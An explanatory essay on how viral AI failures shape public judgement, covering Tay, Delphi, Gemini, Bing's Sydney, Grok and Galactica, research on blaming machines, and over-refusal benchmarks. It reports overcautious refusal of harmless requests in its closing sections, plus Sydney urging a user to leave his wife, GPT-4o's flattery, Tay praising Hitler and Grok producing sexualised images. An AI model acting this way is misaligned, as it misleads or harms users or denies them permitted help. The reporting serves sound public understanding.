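Even a ban on use by children has a failure rate, the share of children who get past the age check. Common Sense Media's testers got past OpenAI's age check every time. The Equity expects Manitoba will have to require photo ID from users, which would be harder to fool but would make adults identify themselves too.

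Age prediction spares most adults the intrusion of verifying their age, but it will mistake some adults for children. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users. If 90% are adults and the system misclassifies 2% of them, 18 million adults would have to verify their age through an outside company to get the ordinary version back.

Strict rules may also deprive teenagers of help. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT refused to give a 13-year-old with an eating disorder a minimum calorie count, identified her symptoms as dangerous and told her to see a paediatrician. A ban would block helpful replies like this as well as bad ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge. The group cites this risk to argue for duties that bind every company, but the risk is also a reason to doubt bans that only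 the largest companies would obey.

A parental alert can do harm even when it works. Amara, a 14-year-old Common Sense Media invented for its tests, lives with an abusive father, and the group counted the missing alerts about her as failures, like the others. A real girl in her position might be in more danger once the alert arrived. OpenAI's reviewers could contact a crisis service instead, but they would have to judge from a chat log whether her father could be trusted.

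## How does one output come to represent a whole system?

Most people know Tay, Delphi and Gemini from a few screenshots, whereas a court hearing a suit against OpenAI may read thousands of a user's messages. Many of the screenshots were genuine, but they were poor evidence of how often the systems failed because they reached the public without the information needed to judge that.

### From screenshot to scandal

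The process usually starts with people looking for strange outputs. Suppose 5,000 people each try 20 prompts on a new chatbot and collectively post the ten worst replies. Everyone else sees 0.01% of the responses, chosen for being bad. The number of acceptable answers is the first information to be lost, and usually only the developer can supply it.

A screenshot also leaves out how many times the user tried, which version of the system replied and what came earlier in the conversation. This mattered little for Delphi's verdicts, because the whole question fitted in the picture, but Tay's dictated posts looked like the chatbot's own opinions without the words "repeat after me". Missing context can also hide a failure, as when a chatbot urged Sewell Setzer to come "home", a message that can look harmless on its own.

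Other people then try the same prompt, which is the best chance of finding out what the screenshot left out. But developers often change the system within days. Anyone who asked Delphi about mashed potatoes after the researchers had corrected its verdict would have got a sensible answer, and might have wrongly concluded that the screenshot was fake.

People with large followings often add an explanation when they share an output. When Elon Musk posted about Gemini's pictures, for example, he also gave his followers a theory about Google's politics. He owned a competing AI company, which is a reason to check the theory.

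Reporters can restore some context by testing the system and questioning the developer, but readers may remember only the worst part. *AI Gossip* (2025) recounts that the journalist Kevin Roose tried Bing's chatbot in early 2023 and found it helpful for summarising news, finding deals and planning holidays, but his article went viral because of his encounter with its Sydney persona. Readers later sent him screenshots of other chatbots that seemed unusually hostile to him, perhaps because newer models had learned from the coverage. If so, one striking output had helped to cause others. The screenshots don't show how common the hostility was, because readers whose chatbots were polite about Roose had no reason to write to him.

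The developer's reply then gives the press a second story. It confirms that the output was real, so outlets that ignored a screenshot can safely report the apology. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes something similar at a New Jersey high school where fake nude images of pupils had circulated. British outlets began covering the story after the local council acknowledged it.

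Richards and colleagues studied records in which editors of the AI Incident Database had tagged 163 press reports as responses to an incident. Only five were statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered, including Microsoft's blog post about Tay and Google's first statement about Gemini. The researchers complained that in such statements companies promised improvement without explaining what they had learned. This criticism is a little unfair to Google, which published a fuller explanation soon after its first statement.

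### Do negative words attract more attention?

The best experimental evidence comes from Upworthy, a website known for clickbait. Its editors wrote several headlines for each story, showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 12,448 of these experiments, with about 53,700 headlines and 205 million views. Because the headlines in each experiment advertised the same story, differences in clicks had to come from the wording.

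Each additional negative word, such as "wrong" or "awful", raised the click-through rate by 2.3% in a headline of average length, while each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes. The average rate was 1.39%, so one negative word would raise it to about 1.42%, or 32 extra clicks per 100,000 views. That increase is useful to an editor but far too small to turn an obscure chatbot into a scandal. Other features of a headline can matter much more. In one experiment, two headlines for the same story had rates of 0.92% and 0.21%.

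Two research groups independently analysed the Upworthy data and got almost identical results before they joined forces, according to LMU's *A new take on an old adage*. Their agreement makes a mistake in the analysis less likely, but both groups used the same sample. The experiments also don't show how much more attention a story about a chatbot's worst answer gets than one about its ordinary answers, because they compared headlines rather than stories.

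The best-known study of sharing is *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017). It used word lists to count "moral-emotional" words, such as "hate", which express both a moral judgement and a feeling, in 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20% more retweets. If the effect compounds, a tweet with three such words would get about 73% more retweets than one with none.

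Tweets about same-sex marriage were shared more when they used positive moral-emotional words and less when they used negative ones. For gun control and climate change, moral-emotional language spread more among people who shared the writer's politics than among those who didn't. A complaint about "woke" AI might therefore circulate widely among conservatives without reaching many other people.

Brady and colleagues did not assign the words at random, so people may have shared those tweets for other reasons. Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, applied the method to six other sets of tweets and found the effect in only two, and in only one after adding the original study's controls. They then counted how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. This absurd measure predicted more sharing in four of the six sets,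 and in five it predicted sharing better than moral-emotional words did on their own.

The original effect has since held up in a larger sample. In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues repeated the study with 849,266 observations and a method they had registered in advance. They also pooled the available estimates. FORRT's online replication entry, *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, quotes the pooled result as 13% more sharing per moral-emotional word, with a range of 6% to 20%. The team overlaps with the original one, though registering the method limits how much the overlap could have influenced the result. It now seems likely that moral-emotional language and sharing are correlated. But finding the correlation again doesn't address Burton and colleagues' main objection, that a correlation in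 such data is weak evidence of a cause.

Readers also tend to overestimate how angry everyone else is. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when they posted, then asked other people how outraged the posts seemed. Readers perceived more outrage than the users reported. In later experiments, misjudging individuals led people to overestimate the outrage of the whole group. A developer that relies on angry posts to judge how the public feels could easily make the same mistake.

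### How repetition becomes belief

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit that psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein built on this idea in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). In an *availability cascade*, people express a belief, which makes examples of it easier to recall. The belief then seems more plausible, so more people express it. Some join in because they take other people's concern as evidence. Others join in, or keep quiet about their doubts, because disagreeing would damage their reputation. Kuran and Sunstein called those who deliberately start or feed a cascade "availability entrepreneurs".

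Tay's case shows that a cascade can grow with little new evidence. People posted more tweets about the incident than Tay had written, and most must have been reacting to the same few outputs. Someone who saw 50 of those tweets might have felt they had 50 reasons to think Tay was racist, when they had seen one or two outputs many times. Concern for reputation may also have discouraged dissent, since few people would want to argue publicly that a chatbot praising Hitler was mostly harmless.

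In more recent research on social media, summarised in PsyPost's *Virality on social media intensifies moral panics according to new study*, shares and likes play a similar role by signalling what people ought to worry about. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), an analysis of users' posts, describes how people combine separate worries about AI into one large story, which makes the danger seem greater than isolated incidents would suggest. Neither finding establishes whether the public was wrong about a particular system. A cascade can spread a true belief, as it did with the belief that Grok's image edits were common.

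Kasperson and colleagues proposed a broader framework in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) to explain why the public sometimes reacts strongly to risks that experts consider small. News of a hazard passes through "stations" such as scientists, reporters, campaigners and government agencies, each of which can strengthen or weaken it. The reaction can then have effects far beyond the original harm, including lost sales, new regulation and distrust of a whole industry. Gemini's pictures of Vikings fit this framework well, since they did little direct damage but helped to bring about the US order against "woke AI".

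The framework also covers *attenuation*, where a serious risk gets too little attention. Richards and colleagues found very few recorded responses to cases in which governments had harmed the public with AI, even though some of those cases involved wrongful arrests. Being arrested because of a mistaken face match is far worse than reading an offensive tweet, but thousands of strangers can't try the system that led to the arrest for themselves.

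Both theories explain scandals better than they predict them. A framework that lets each station strengthen or weaken the signal is consistent with almost any outcome, and Google could not have used either theory to predict which of Gemini's odd pictures would spread widely.

### Which failures enter the record

The most direct evidence on AI comes from incident databases, which show what people reported, not how one output spread. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass before it enters a database: someone must detect it, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it, and the database must then pick up the report and accept it as within scope. A shocking chatbot output that goes viral and draws a company statement is one of the paper's examples of an incident very likely to get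 through, while a slow harm to people in a poor or remote place is likely to drop out.

That ranking is the researchers' judgement, not a measurement. But differences at each filter would multiply. If a viral output had a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, it would enter the database 53% of the time. A slow harm with a 50% chance at each would enter 1.6% of the time, so the database would overstate how common viral outputs are relative to slow harms by a factor of about 34.

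Other researchers who use these databases report similar problems. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that the records favour sudden, alarming events over slow ones such as growing dependence on a chatbot, and notes that no record contains a child's own account. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which covers 1,901 incidents, adds that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies.

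Counting the press reports listed for each incident doesn't solve the problem. Richards and colleagues found that a single contributor often submits most of the reports on an incident. One such contributor told them about stopping when new articles added nothing interesting or when time ran out. The AI Incident Database entry for Delphi also gives no failure rate, so readers can't learn from it that crowdworkers accepted most of Delphi's verdicts.

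The number of reported AI incidents grows when more people use AI or when reporters take more interest in it, so a rising count does not by itself show that AI is becoming more dangerous. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) cites several studies that found a sharp increase in news about AI. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to separate these causes by combining incident reports with estimates of use and with Google search trends, which track public attention. Comparing companies also requires estimates of use, because a company with 100 incidents and a billion users has a tenth as many incidents per user as one with 10 incidents and 10 million users.

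### When a chatbot "apologises"

In the first days of 2026, several headlines reported that Grok had admitted to or apologised for making sexualised images of children, but a user had prompted the chatbot to write about the incident. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, a newsletter article, collected examples, including "Grok says" from Reuters and "Grok Apologizes" from Newsweek. Reuters received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies" when it asked xAI for comment.

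The article argues that such headlines let xAI's executives escape scrutiny, because readers will assume that somebody at the company has found the problem and is fixing it. This seems right. CNBC reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the fault, a promise that no employee had made and nobody could hold the company to. The chatbot's explanation, "lapses in safeguards", was worthless as evidence, since a language model can write a plausible account of its own failure without knowing the cause. Such headlines also obscure the role of the users who asked for the pictures.

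It is less clear how much protection xAI got. Engadget put "apology" in quotation marks, and several governments opened investigations within weeks. The article offers no evidence of whom readers who saw the headlines blamed. An experiment could test this by showing people the same story under "Grok apologises" or "xAI declines to comment" and asking who was responsible.

Personification can also make a single output seem more representative than it is. If a man praises genocide once, we reasonably conclude something about his character, even if he is usually polite. A reader who thinks of a chatbot as a person will draw the same conclusion from one screenshot. This can be a mistake, because a model that endorses genocide in response to one prompt may condemn it when the prompt is reworded. Personification can therefore lead the public to judge a system more harshly, even though it also spares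 the developer some blame.

### When is a viral output good evidence?

A viral output is good evidence that a failure is possible, and sometimes that is all the public needs to know. Users exposed GPT-4o's flattery, Bing's trouble with long conversations and some of Delphi's prejudices after the developers' own tests had missed them. Publicity also gave the developers more reason to act quickly.

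A screenshot of one failure is weak evidence of how often a system fails. Suppose one chatbot fails once in 10,000 responses and another once in a million, and each gives 10 million responses in its first week. The first will fail about 1,000 times and the second about 10 times. Both will almost certainly produce a shocking screenshot, so the screenshot is almost no help in telling them apart, even though one fails a hundred times as often. A random sample of 10,000 responses would be far more useful, because it would have a 63% chance of containing a failure if it came from the first chatbot and a 1% chance if it came from the second.

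Reporters can't sample a system's conversations because they are private, but they can print the full prompt and say how many times they tried it. If a prompt produced 2 bad replies in 20 attempts, the true rate for that prompt would probably lie between 1% and 32%. Even this wide range would show readers that the failure was neither a fluke nor the system's usual answer, which a screenshot can't show.

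## Do people judge machines' moral errors more harshly than human ones?

People may draw stronger conclusions from a chatbot's bad answer than from a person's mistake, even though one bad answer is weak evidence of how often the chatbot fails. Psychologists have tested this in many experiments, with mixed results. After seeing both make mistakes, people tend to lose trust in an algorithm faster than in a person. They tend to blame machines more than humans for accidents and physical injuries, but blame humans more for discrimination.

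Most of these experiments use *vignettes*, short descriptions of an event. Researchers randomly tell some participants that a machine acted and others that a person did. They often report the result as *Cohen's d*, the difference between the two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation. A random member of the harsher group would give a harsher answer than a random member of the other group about 60% of the time if d is 0.35, and about 87% of the time if d is 1.6.

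### Losing trust after an error

*Algorithm aversion* is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm's, even when the algorithm is more accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether seeing errors causes it. In their first experiment, 361 people predicted how well business students had done, using details from their applications. Beforehand, some participants saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model next to the true results. Others made 15 forecasts themselves and got the same feedback, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next ten forecasts or their own.

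The model was off by about 23 percentiles on average and the participants by about 27, but people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same when 354 people chose between the model and a stranger. They also found it in an online task about air travel, with 410 people and then 1,036 in a repeat, although the model's average error was only about half the participants'. In another experiment, 206 people saw both sets of forecasts, and the aversion persisted under three payment rules.

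The reported test statistics imply that seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it, with effect sizes (d) between 0.2 and 0.7. Seeing the human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human by a d of at most 0.24, and the drop was statistically significant in only one of four experiments.

The evidence was less consistent than this summary suggests. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the large replication because some similar studies had found weaker effects. In the smaller air-travel experiment, the effect among people who had seen the model outperform them could have been due to chance, though the replication found a clear effect in that group too.

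Later research also limits the finding. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, review studies in which people had no preference between an algorithm and a human adviser until they saw mistakes, and one in which an algorithm lost no extra trust after errors if it could learn. Dietvorst's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people preferred algorithms for numerical estimates, though they cite earlier work in which people trusted their friends over algorithms to recommend books, films and jokes. Moral advice is probably more like recommending a book than forecasting air travel, because there is no agreed number to check it against.

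### Why absurd mistakes cost so much trust

Hardly any human adviser would approve of genocide. In the lab experiments of *Human Learning about AI* (2024), people treated an AI's failure on a task humans find easy as strong evidence about its overall performance. An earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), also describes a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice. Users drew strong conclusions from unhelpful answers that were unlike a human's, even though other answers were equally unhelpful.

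This kind of inference works well for people. If one adviser in ten has bad moral judgement, and those with bad judgement are 100 times as likely as the rest to approve of genocide, then hearing an adviser approve of it should raise your suspicion of bad judgement from 10% to 92%. For an AI system that stumbles over odd wording, the ratio might be only two, and your suspicion should then rise to 18%. Nobody knows the real ratio for Delphi, but most of its verdicts were acceptable, even though a few were terrible. A user could still reasonably refuse to take advice from a system that ever approves of genocide.

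High expectations may make an AI's moral failure more disappointing. In nine experiments with 3,895 participants, Myers and Everett found in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that people infer an AI's morality from its intelligence. In a pilot study with 362 people, participants rated a language model comparable to current ones, then read about a breakthrough. Those who read that it had become more intelligent then rated it as more moral, but also as more dangerous. These experiments measured expectations, not reactions to a failure. A company that advertises a chatbot's intelligence may lead people to expect it to be moral, but people who also expect danger might find a moral failure less surprising.

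### Does one AI's failure count against others?

Longoni and colleagues found that people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's, which they call *algorithmic transference*. They ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In one, 205 people read about an algorithm or a person cutting a disabled Arkansas woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely an algorithm or person working for Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person (d = 0.36). The gap was almost the same in a representative US sample of 300 people and among 202 people with technical backgrounds.

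Every group in these three studies read about a failure, so the gap could partly reflect what people already thought of algorithms. A further study, with 502 people, reduced this problem by telling everyone that 35–40% of unemployment benefit calculations were inaccurate. The gap was larger (d = 0.55), and people who knew more about AI generalised just as much. Participants thought algorithms resembled one another more than people do, and this belief statistically accounted for most of the gap. In another study, the gap disappeared when the researchers told people that the algorithms differed a lot.

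Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, found a more complicated pattern for deliberate wrongdoing. In their vignette, an office assistant installs malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, and the damage gets colleagues into trouble. In a neutral version, the assistant installs ordinary software. Their first experiment compared chatbot and human assistants in a sample of about 720 people. One assistant's wrongdoing damaged the reputation of the whole group, whether chatbot or human, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly between the two.

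In their second experiment, they asked 684 people about AIs and humans in general. Wrongdoing by one AI raised the average immorality rating of all AIs from 2.51 to 3.61 on a seven-point scale (d ≈ 0.8). Wrongdoing by one human barely changed the rating of all humans, which was 4.05 after the neutral story and 4.15 after the immoral one.

Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, but their participants still thought AIs less immoral than humans after reading about the malicious AI. People also know much more about humanity than about AI. If you have known 1,000 people and 100 behaved badly, meeting another who does raises your estimate of the share who behave badly from 10% to about 10.1%. If you have used ten AI systems and one behaved badly, another bad one raises your estimate from 10% to 18%. A larger change of opinion about AIs can therefore be a sensible response to having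 little evidence.

It is also unclear whether people judged the guilty AI itself more harshly than the guilty human. Manoli and colleagues write that the chatbot's immorality rating rose more than the human's in the first experiment, but the averages they report show a larger rise for the human. In the second experiment, participants rated the human as more immoral than the AI.

Generalising from one system to another can be more reasonable for chatbots than for benefits software, because several products may use the same model, as Google Search and the Gemini app do. But Tay's posts were poor evidence about chatbots that other companies had built differently.

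### Accidents, intentions and discrimination

In *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021), the researchers compared reactions to human and machine actions among 5,904 people in the US. They concluded that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* describes the statistical model behind this conclusion. In simplified form, it is:

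Wrongness of a machine's act ≈ a × harm

Wrongness of a human's act ≈ b × harm × intention

If, for illustration, a is 0.5 and b is 1, a machine's act with a harm of 8 out of 10 would score 4 whether or not it looked deliberate. A human's act with the same harm would score 0.8 if it was almost entirely accidental (an intention of 0.1) and 7.2 if it was almost entirely deliberate (0.9). People would therefore judge the machine more harshly than the human for an accident, but less harshly for a deliberate wrong.

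The kind of harm matters too. Hidalgo and colleagues found that people judged machines more harshly in scenarios involving physical harm, and humans more harshly in those involving unfairness. In one scenario from *Trusting machines versus humans. We must understand the difference* (Hidalgo, 2021), people thought plagiarised song lyrics were worse if a human had written them. They also rated bias in hiring and university admissions as slightly worse when it came from a human. The lyrics scenario is the closest of these to a chatbot's reply, and it suggests that people would judge a chatbot more leniently than a human.

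Other researchers have found similar leniency. Longoni and colleagues cite work by Bigman and others in which discrimination by an algorithm caused less moral outrage than discrimination by a person. They also cite a study in which people responded less negatively to a brand's scandal when an algorithm had caused the harm. Bonnefon's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI* (2025) describes research by Zhang and others in which unfair treatment by a machine desensitised people to wrongdoing more than unfair treatment by a human did.

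People who are lenient towards a machine may still blame its maker. In an experiment by Stuart and Kneer, which Manoli and colleagues summarise, 513 people read about a risky decision by a person, an AI or a corporation. When the decision led to harm, they blamed the AI least. Stuart and Kneer attribute this to people looking for a human to hold responsible. Hidalgo and colleagues likewise found that delegating work to AI tends to move responsibility up the chain of command. This pattern fits the Gemini scandal, where critics attributed intentions to Google's staff and called for its chief executive to resign. It fits Tay less well, since the later press coverage mostly blamed Twitter users.

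### Do people want machines to make moral decisions at all?

Some people object to machines making moral decisions before anything has gone wrong. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018), participants rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for a machine or a human to make certain decisions. Each of the four studies below had roughly 220 to 240 participants from the US and Canada.

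| Decision | Average for machine | Average for human | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 2.80 | 4.33 | 1.60 |
| Whether to grant parole | 1.80 | 3.42 | 1.61 |
| Risky surgery, after which a child dies | 1.91 | 2.81 | 0.79 |
| Drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 1.69 | 2.97 | 1.26 |

These gaps are much larger than those Longoni and colleagues found. The surgery and drone vignettes probably exaggerated the gaps by describing the human as compassionate and the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", but the driving and parole vignettes didn't use that description and had even larger gaps. Bigman and Gray also found the aversion when the machine's decision turned out well, so fear of bad outcomes can't fully explain it. The aversion was partly related to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel.

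These ratings measure who people think should have the power to decide, not how much they blame a machine for an error. People objected less when the machine only advised a human. Chatbots mostly give advice, so their developers might expect fewer objections.

In four studies with 2,604 participants, Myers and Everett found that people expect machines to give *utilitarian* moral advice, which favours whatever produces the most good overall, even at one person's expense (*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, 2025). They also found that people distrust advisers who give such advice. According to Bonnefon, people who agreed with a machine's advice still expected to disagree with it in future. A chatbot could therefore agree with a user on every moral question so far and still not earn much trust.

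People also seem to want robots to act differently from humans in a trolley problem, where pulling a lever sacrifices one person to save several others. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes research by Malle and colleagues, who found that people expected a robot to pull the lever and judged a human less severely for not pulling it. So a robot may be criticized for refusing to make a utilitarian choice, even though people distrust a machine that recommends one. Bonnefon cites two newer papers, on the trolley problem and on euthanasia, that together report over 20 studies. The need for so many studies suggests that small details of a dilemma can change people's judgments.

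### What self-driving cars add

Self-driving cars make the comparison more concrete because human drivers and machines can cause the same accident. In a study by Hong that Manoli and colleagues describe, 248 people read about crashes and consistently blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, especially when the crash was severe. But Longoni and colleagues cite two studies in which people found it more acceptable for an automated car to harm a pedestrian than for a human driver to. These findings may be compatible, since people can think a car's choice was permissible and still blame the car for the crash.

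Bonnefon also describes experiments by Arnestad and colleagues (2024) on cars that let a human take over. People strongly preferred cars with this option, but it made them blame the car less after a crash, even when nobody could have taken control in time. A warning that a chatbot makes mistakes might similarly shift blame to a user who had no realistic chance of noticing the error. The experiments didn't test chatbots, but the possibility is worrying because OpenAI has already cited a suicidal teenager's "misuse" of ChatGPT in its defence.

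People can also demand that machines be safer than the average human without any special hostility to machines. A driver who believes she crashes half as often as average would think she had doubled her risk if she switched to a self-driving car that was as safe as the average driver, so she would want the car to be at least twice as safe as that before she used it. If she overestimates her own driving, her demand will be too strict, but it still comes from comparing the car with herself.

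The same reasoning applies even more strongly to moral judgement. Few people think they would ever endorse genocide or encourage a child to die. If they compare a chatbot with themselves, its failure rate on such questions has to be close to zero for it to look as good.

### From vignettes to real backlash

These experiments suggest that people will judge a machine's error especially harshly if it causes physical harm, looks like an accident that competent design would have prevented, or involves a question anyone would get right. The alleged failures of companion chatbots have all three features, so the anger about them is to be expected from this research. The research also gives some reason to expect worse reactions when a machine makes the decision itself, or when people can attribute a bad intention to the company behind it.

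The experiments predict the reactions to Tay, Delphi and Gemini less well. Those systems mainly offended people through racism or unfair treatment of groups, for which participants tend to judge machines more leniently than humans. People can still strongly condemn a machine for racism, even if they would judge a human more harshly. A vignette about an unnamed algorithm also gives participants no well-known target for their anger, whereas Gemini came from one of the world's largest companies during a political argument about diversity.

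Backlash also depends more on the angriest people than on the average person. If only people at least two standard deviations angrier than average post a complaint, 2.3% of readers will complain. Making everyone 0.35 standard deviations angrier would raise that to about 5%, so an effect that looks modest in an experiment could double the number of complaints. But the number of people who see a bad output can vary by a factor of thousands, so visibility will often matter far more than any bias against machines.

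Participants in an experiment also have to give an opinion, usually once and in private. In a real scandal, most people can ignore the story, and those who respond may already have seen what others think. The experiments can isolate the effect of replacing a human with a machine, but they can't show how large a scandal will become.

Real scandals have the opposite weakness, because there is no matching case in which a human did the same thing. BlenderBot 3's users were offensive more often than the bot, but they did not represent Meta, so the bad headlines about the bot don't necessarily show a double standard. A closer comparison for Tay would be a Microsoft employee who praised Hitler from the company's official account. Microsoft would probably have removed that person within a day too, however many harmless posts they had written before.

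## What did developers change, and what did the changes cost?

A company would probably dismiss an employee who praised Hitler from its official account, but it has more options with an AI system.

| Response | Episode | Time taken | Did the failure return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the system | Tay | 16 hours | Tay misbehaved again when Microsoft accidentally put it back online |
| Withdraw the demo | Galactica | Three days | The demo stayed closed, but anyone could still get the model |
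| Pause one feature | Gemini's images of people | A day after the images spread widely | Unclear; Google warned of further errors when the feature came back |
| Restrict use | Bing's chatbot | Days | Unclear; Microsoft published no failure rate |
| Add warnings | Delphi | Days | Yes, since a warning doesn't change the verdicts |
| Roll back | GPT-4o | Four days after release began | The older version reportedly still flattered users |
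| Retrain on the failures | Delphi+ | Results published in 2025 | Errors on the human-rights test fell from 1.3% to 0.7% |
| Defend and continue | BlenderBot 3 | No interruption | Yes; crowdworkers judged 1.1% of its messages inappropriate |

Developers can quickly withdraw or pause a system, limit its use, or add warnings because none of these steps changes the trained model. Except for warnings, these steps also limit or remove the system for people who had no trouble with it, as Bing's users soon found.

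### Sydney and the five-turn limit

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, wrote that the new Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. He changed his mind a week later in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023). He told The Ringer (2023) that he had seen screenshots from people testing the chatbot's limits, so he tried it himself on the evening of 14 February. They talked for about two hours and exchanged about 10,000 words. The chatbot told him its name was Sydney and said it loved him. According to Fortune (2023), it also tried to convince him that he was unhappy in his marriage and should leave his wife.

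Roose conceded in *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023), The Irish Times' reprint of his column, that he had pushed the chatbot "out of its comfort zone". His testing therefore partly elicited the failure, though he had not asked the chatbot to break up his marriage.

Microsoft said such conversations happened because a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone. These problems would reinforce each other as a conversation went on.

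Microsoft's 71% approval figure covered AI-written answers, but even a rating for all chats would barely have reflected failures in long ones. Only 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so if all of those had gone badly, overall approval would have fallen by at most one percentage point.

Microsoft first limited chats to five turns per session, where a turn is one question and one reply. That was a third of the length at which it had noticed trouble. The company said most people found their answers within five turns, but many users asked for longer chats, and it soon raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day. The limits rose to 10 and 120 on 8 March, according to Digital Trends (2023), and to 20 and 200 by 25 March, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). By June they were 30 and 300 (Windows Central's *Bing Chat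 increases turn limit to 30*).

Less than six weeks after Roose's column, users could again hold conversations longer than 15 questions. The limit could then no longer prevent the original failure, so users depended on Microsoft having improved the chatbot. When Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi announced the March increase to 10 turns, he cited "steady progress with quality of experience" but gave no figures. Raising the limit in steps was still sensible, since Microsoft could have stopped if the failure had recurred at 10 turns. Microsoft could also have avoided much of the scandal by starting with a low limit.

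### Was Meta right to close Galactica?

Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, on 15 November 2022. Meta had trained it on data including 48 million papers and advertised it as able to summarise research, solve maths problems and write encyclopaedia articles. Critics found that it also wrote plausible falsehoods, and Meta took the demo down on 17 November, according to VentureBeat (2023). Silicon UK's *Meta Galactica AI Model Suspended After Problems* also mentions reports of racist and dangerous output.

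MIT Technology Review accused Meta of "hubris", in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Meta's Latest Large Language Model Survived Only Three Days Online*. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, complained about the negative response, according to The Conversation.

The critics had a good argument about how Meta presented Galactica. Students can't easily spot a false claim in convincing scientific prose, and Meta had recommended the model for tasks where this matters. But closing the demo was a poor way to prevent deliberate misuse, because Meta left the code available. People who could run the model themselves could still mass-produce fake papers, and curious scientists without that skill lost access. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also produced false claims, two weeks after the demo closed.

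Meta might have done better to keep the Galactica demo online and withdraw its claims about what the model could do. That same autumn, it kept BlenderBot 3 running despite bad headlines, and its researchers got 2.76 million messages to study. They could hardly have learned as much from the three days Galactica was online.

### Measuring over-refusal

A developer that keeps its system online after a scandal often makes it more cautious, and can overcorrect, as Microsoft did with Zo. Researchers measure the resulting over-refusal with tests such as XSTest (2023) and OR-Bench (2024), which use harmless requests that look harmful. XSTest also pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure. For example, a model might be asked how to kill a frozen computer program and how to kill a person. If it refuses both, it is probably reacting to the word "kill".

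Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, combine two rates:

Over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt)

Harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | harmful prompt)

Each rate is misleading alone, because a model can get a perfect score on the second by refusing everything. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 models that anyone can download. These are four of their results on OR-Bench:

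| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across the 21 models, how often a model refused harmless requests had almost no correlation with how often it gave harmful answers (r = −0.03). This suggests that safety doesn't always require refusing harmless requests. Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both. But a comparison between models doesn't show what happens when a developer rushes to make one model more cautious. A company facing a scandal may well choose a crude filter because it has no time to build a better one.

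Excessive caution can also hurt the groups it is meant to protect. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. When one prompt expressed pride in being Jewish, Llama-3-8B declined to respond in case its answer seemed discriminatory.

Newer models do much better on the older tests for over-refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test suites and found little room left for improvement on these older tests. Developers may have trained their models on similar prompts, so the results are weaker evidence of how the models handle unpublished requests.

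Unnecessary refusals have also reappeared in models that accept speech. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless spoken requests that sounded harmful, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. Refusals fell when the researchers added a written description of the background. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) still listed "unnecessary refusals" among the faults it was working on in ChatGPT, but gave no rate.

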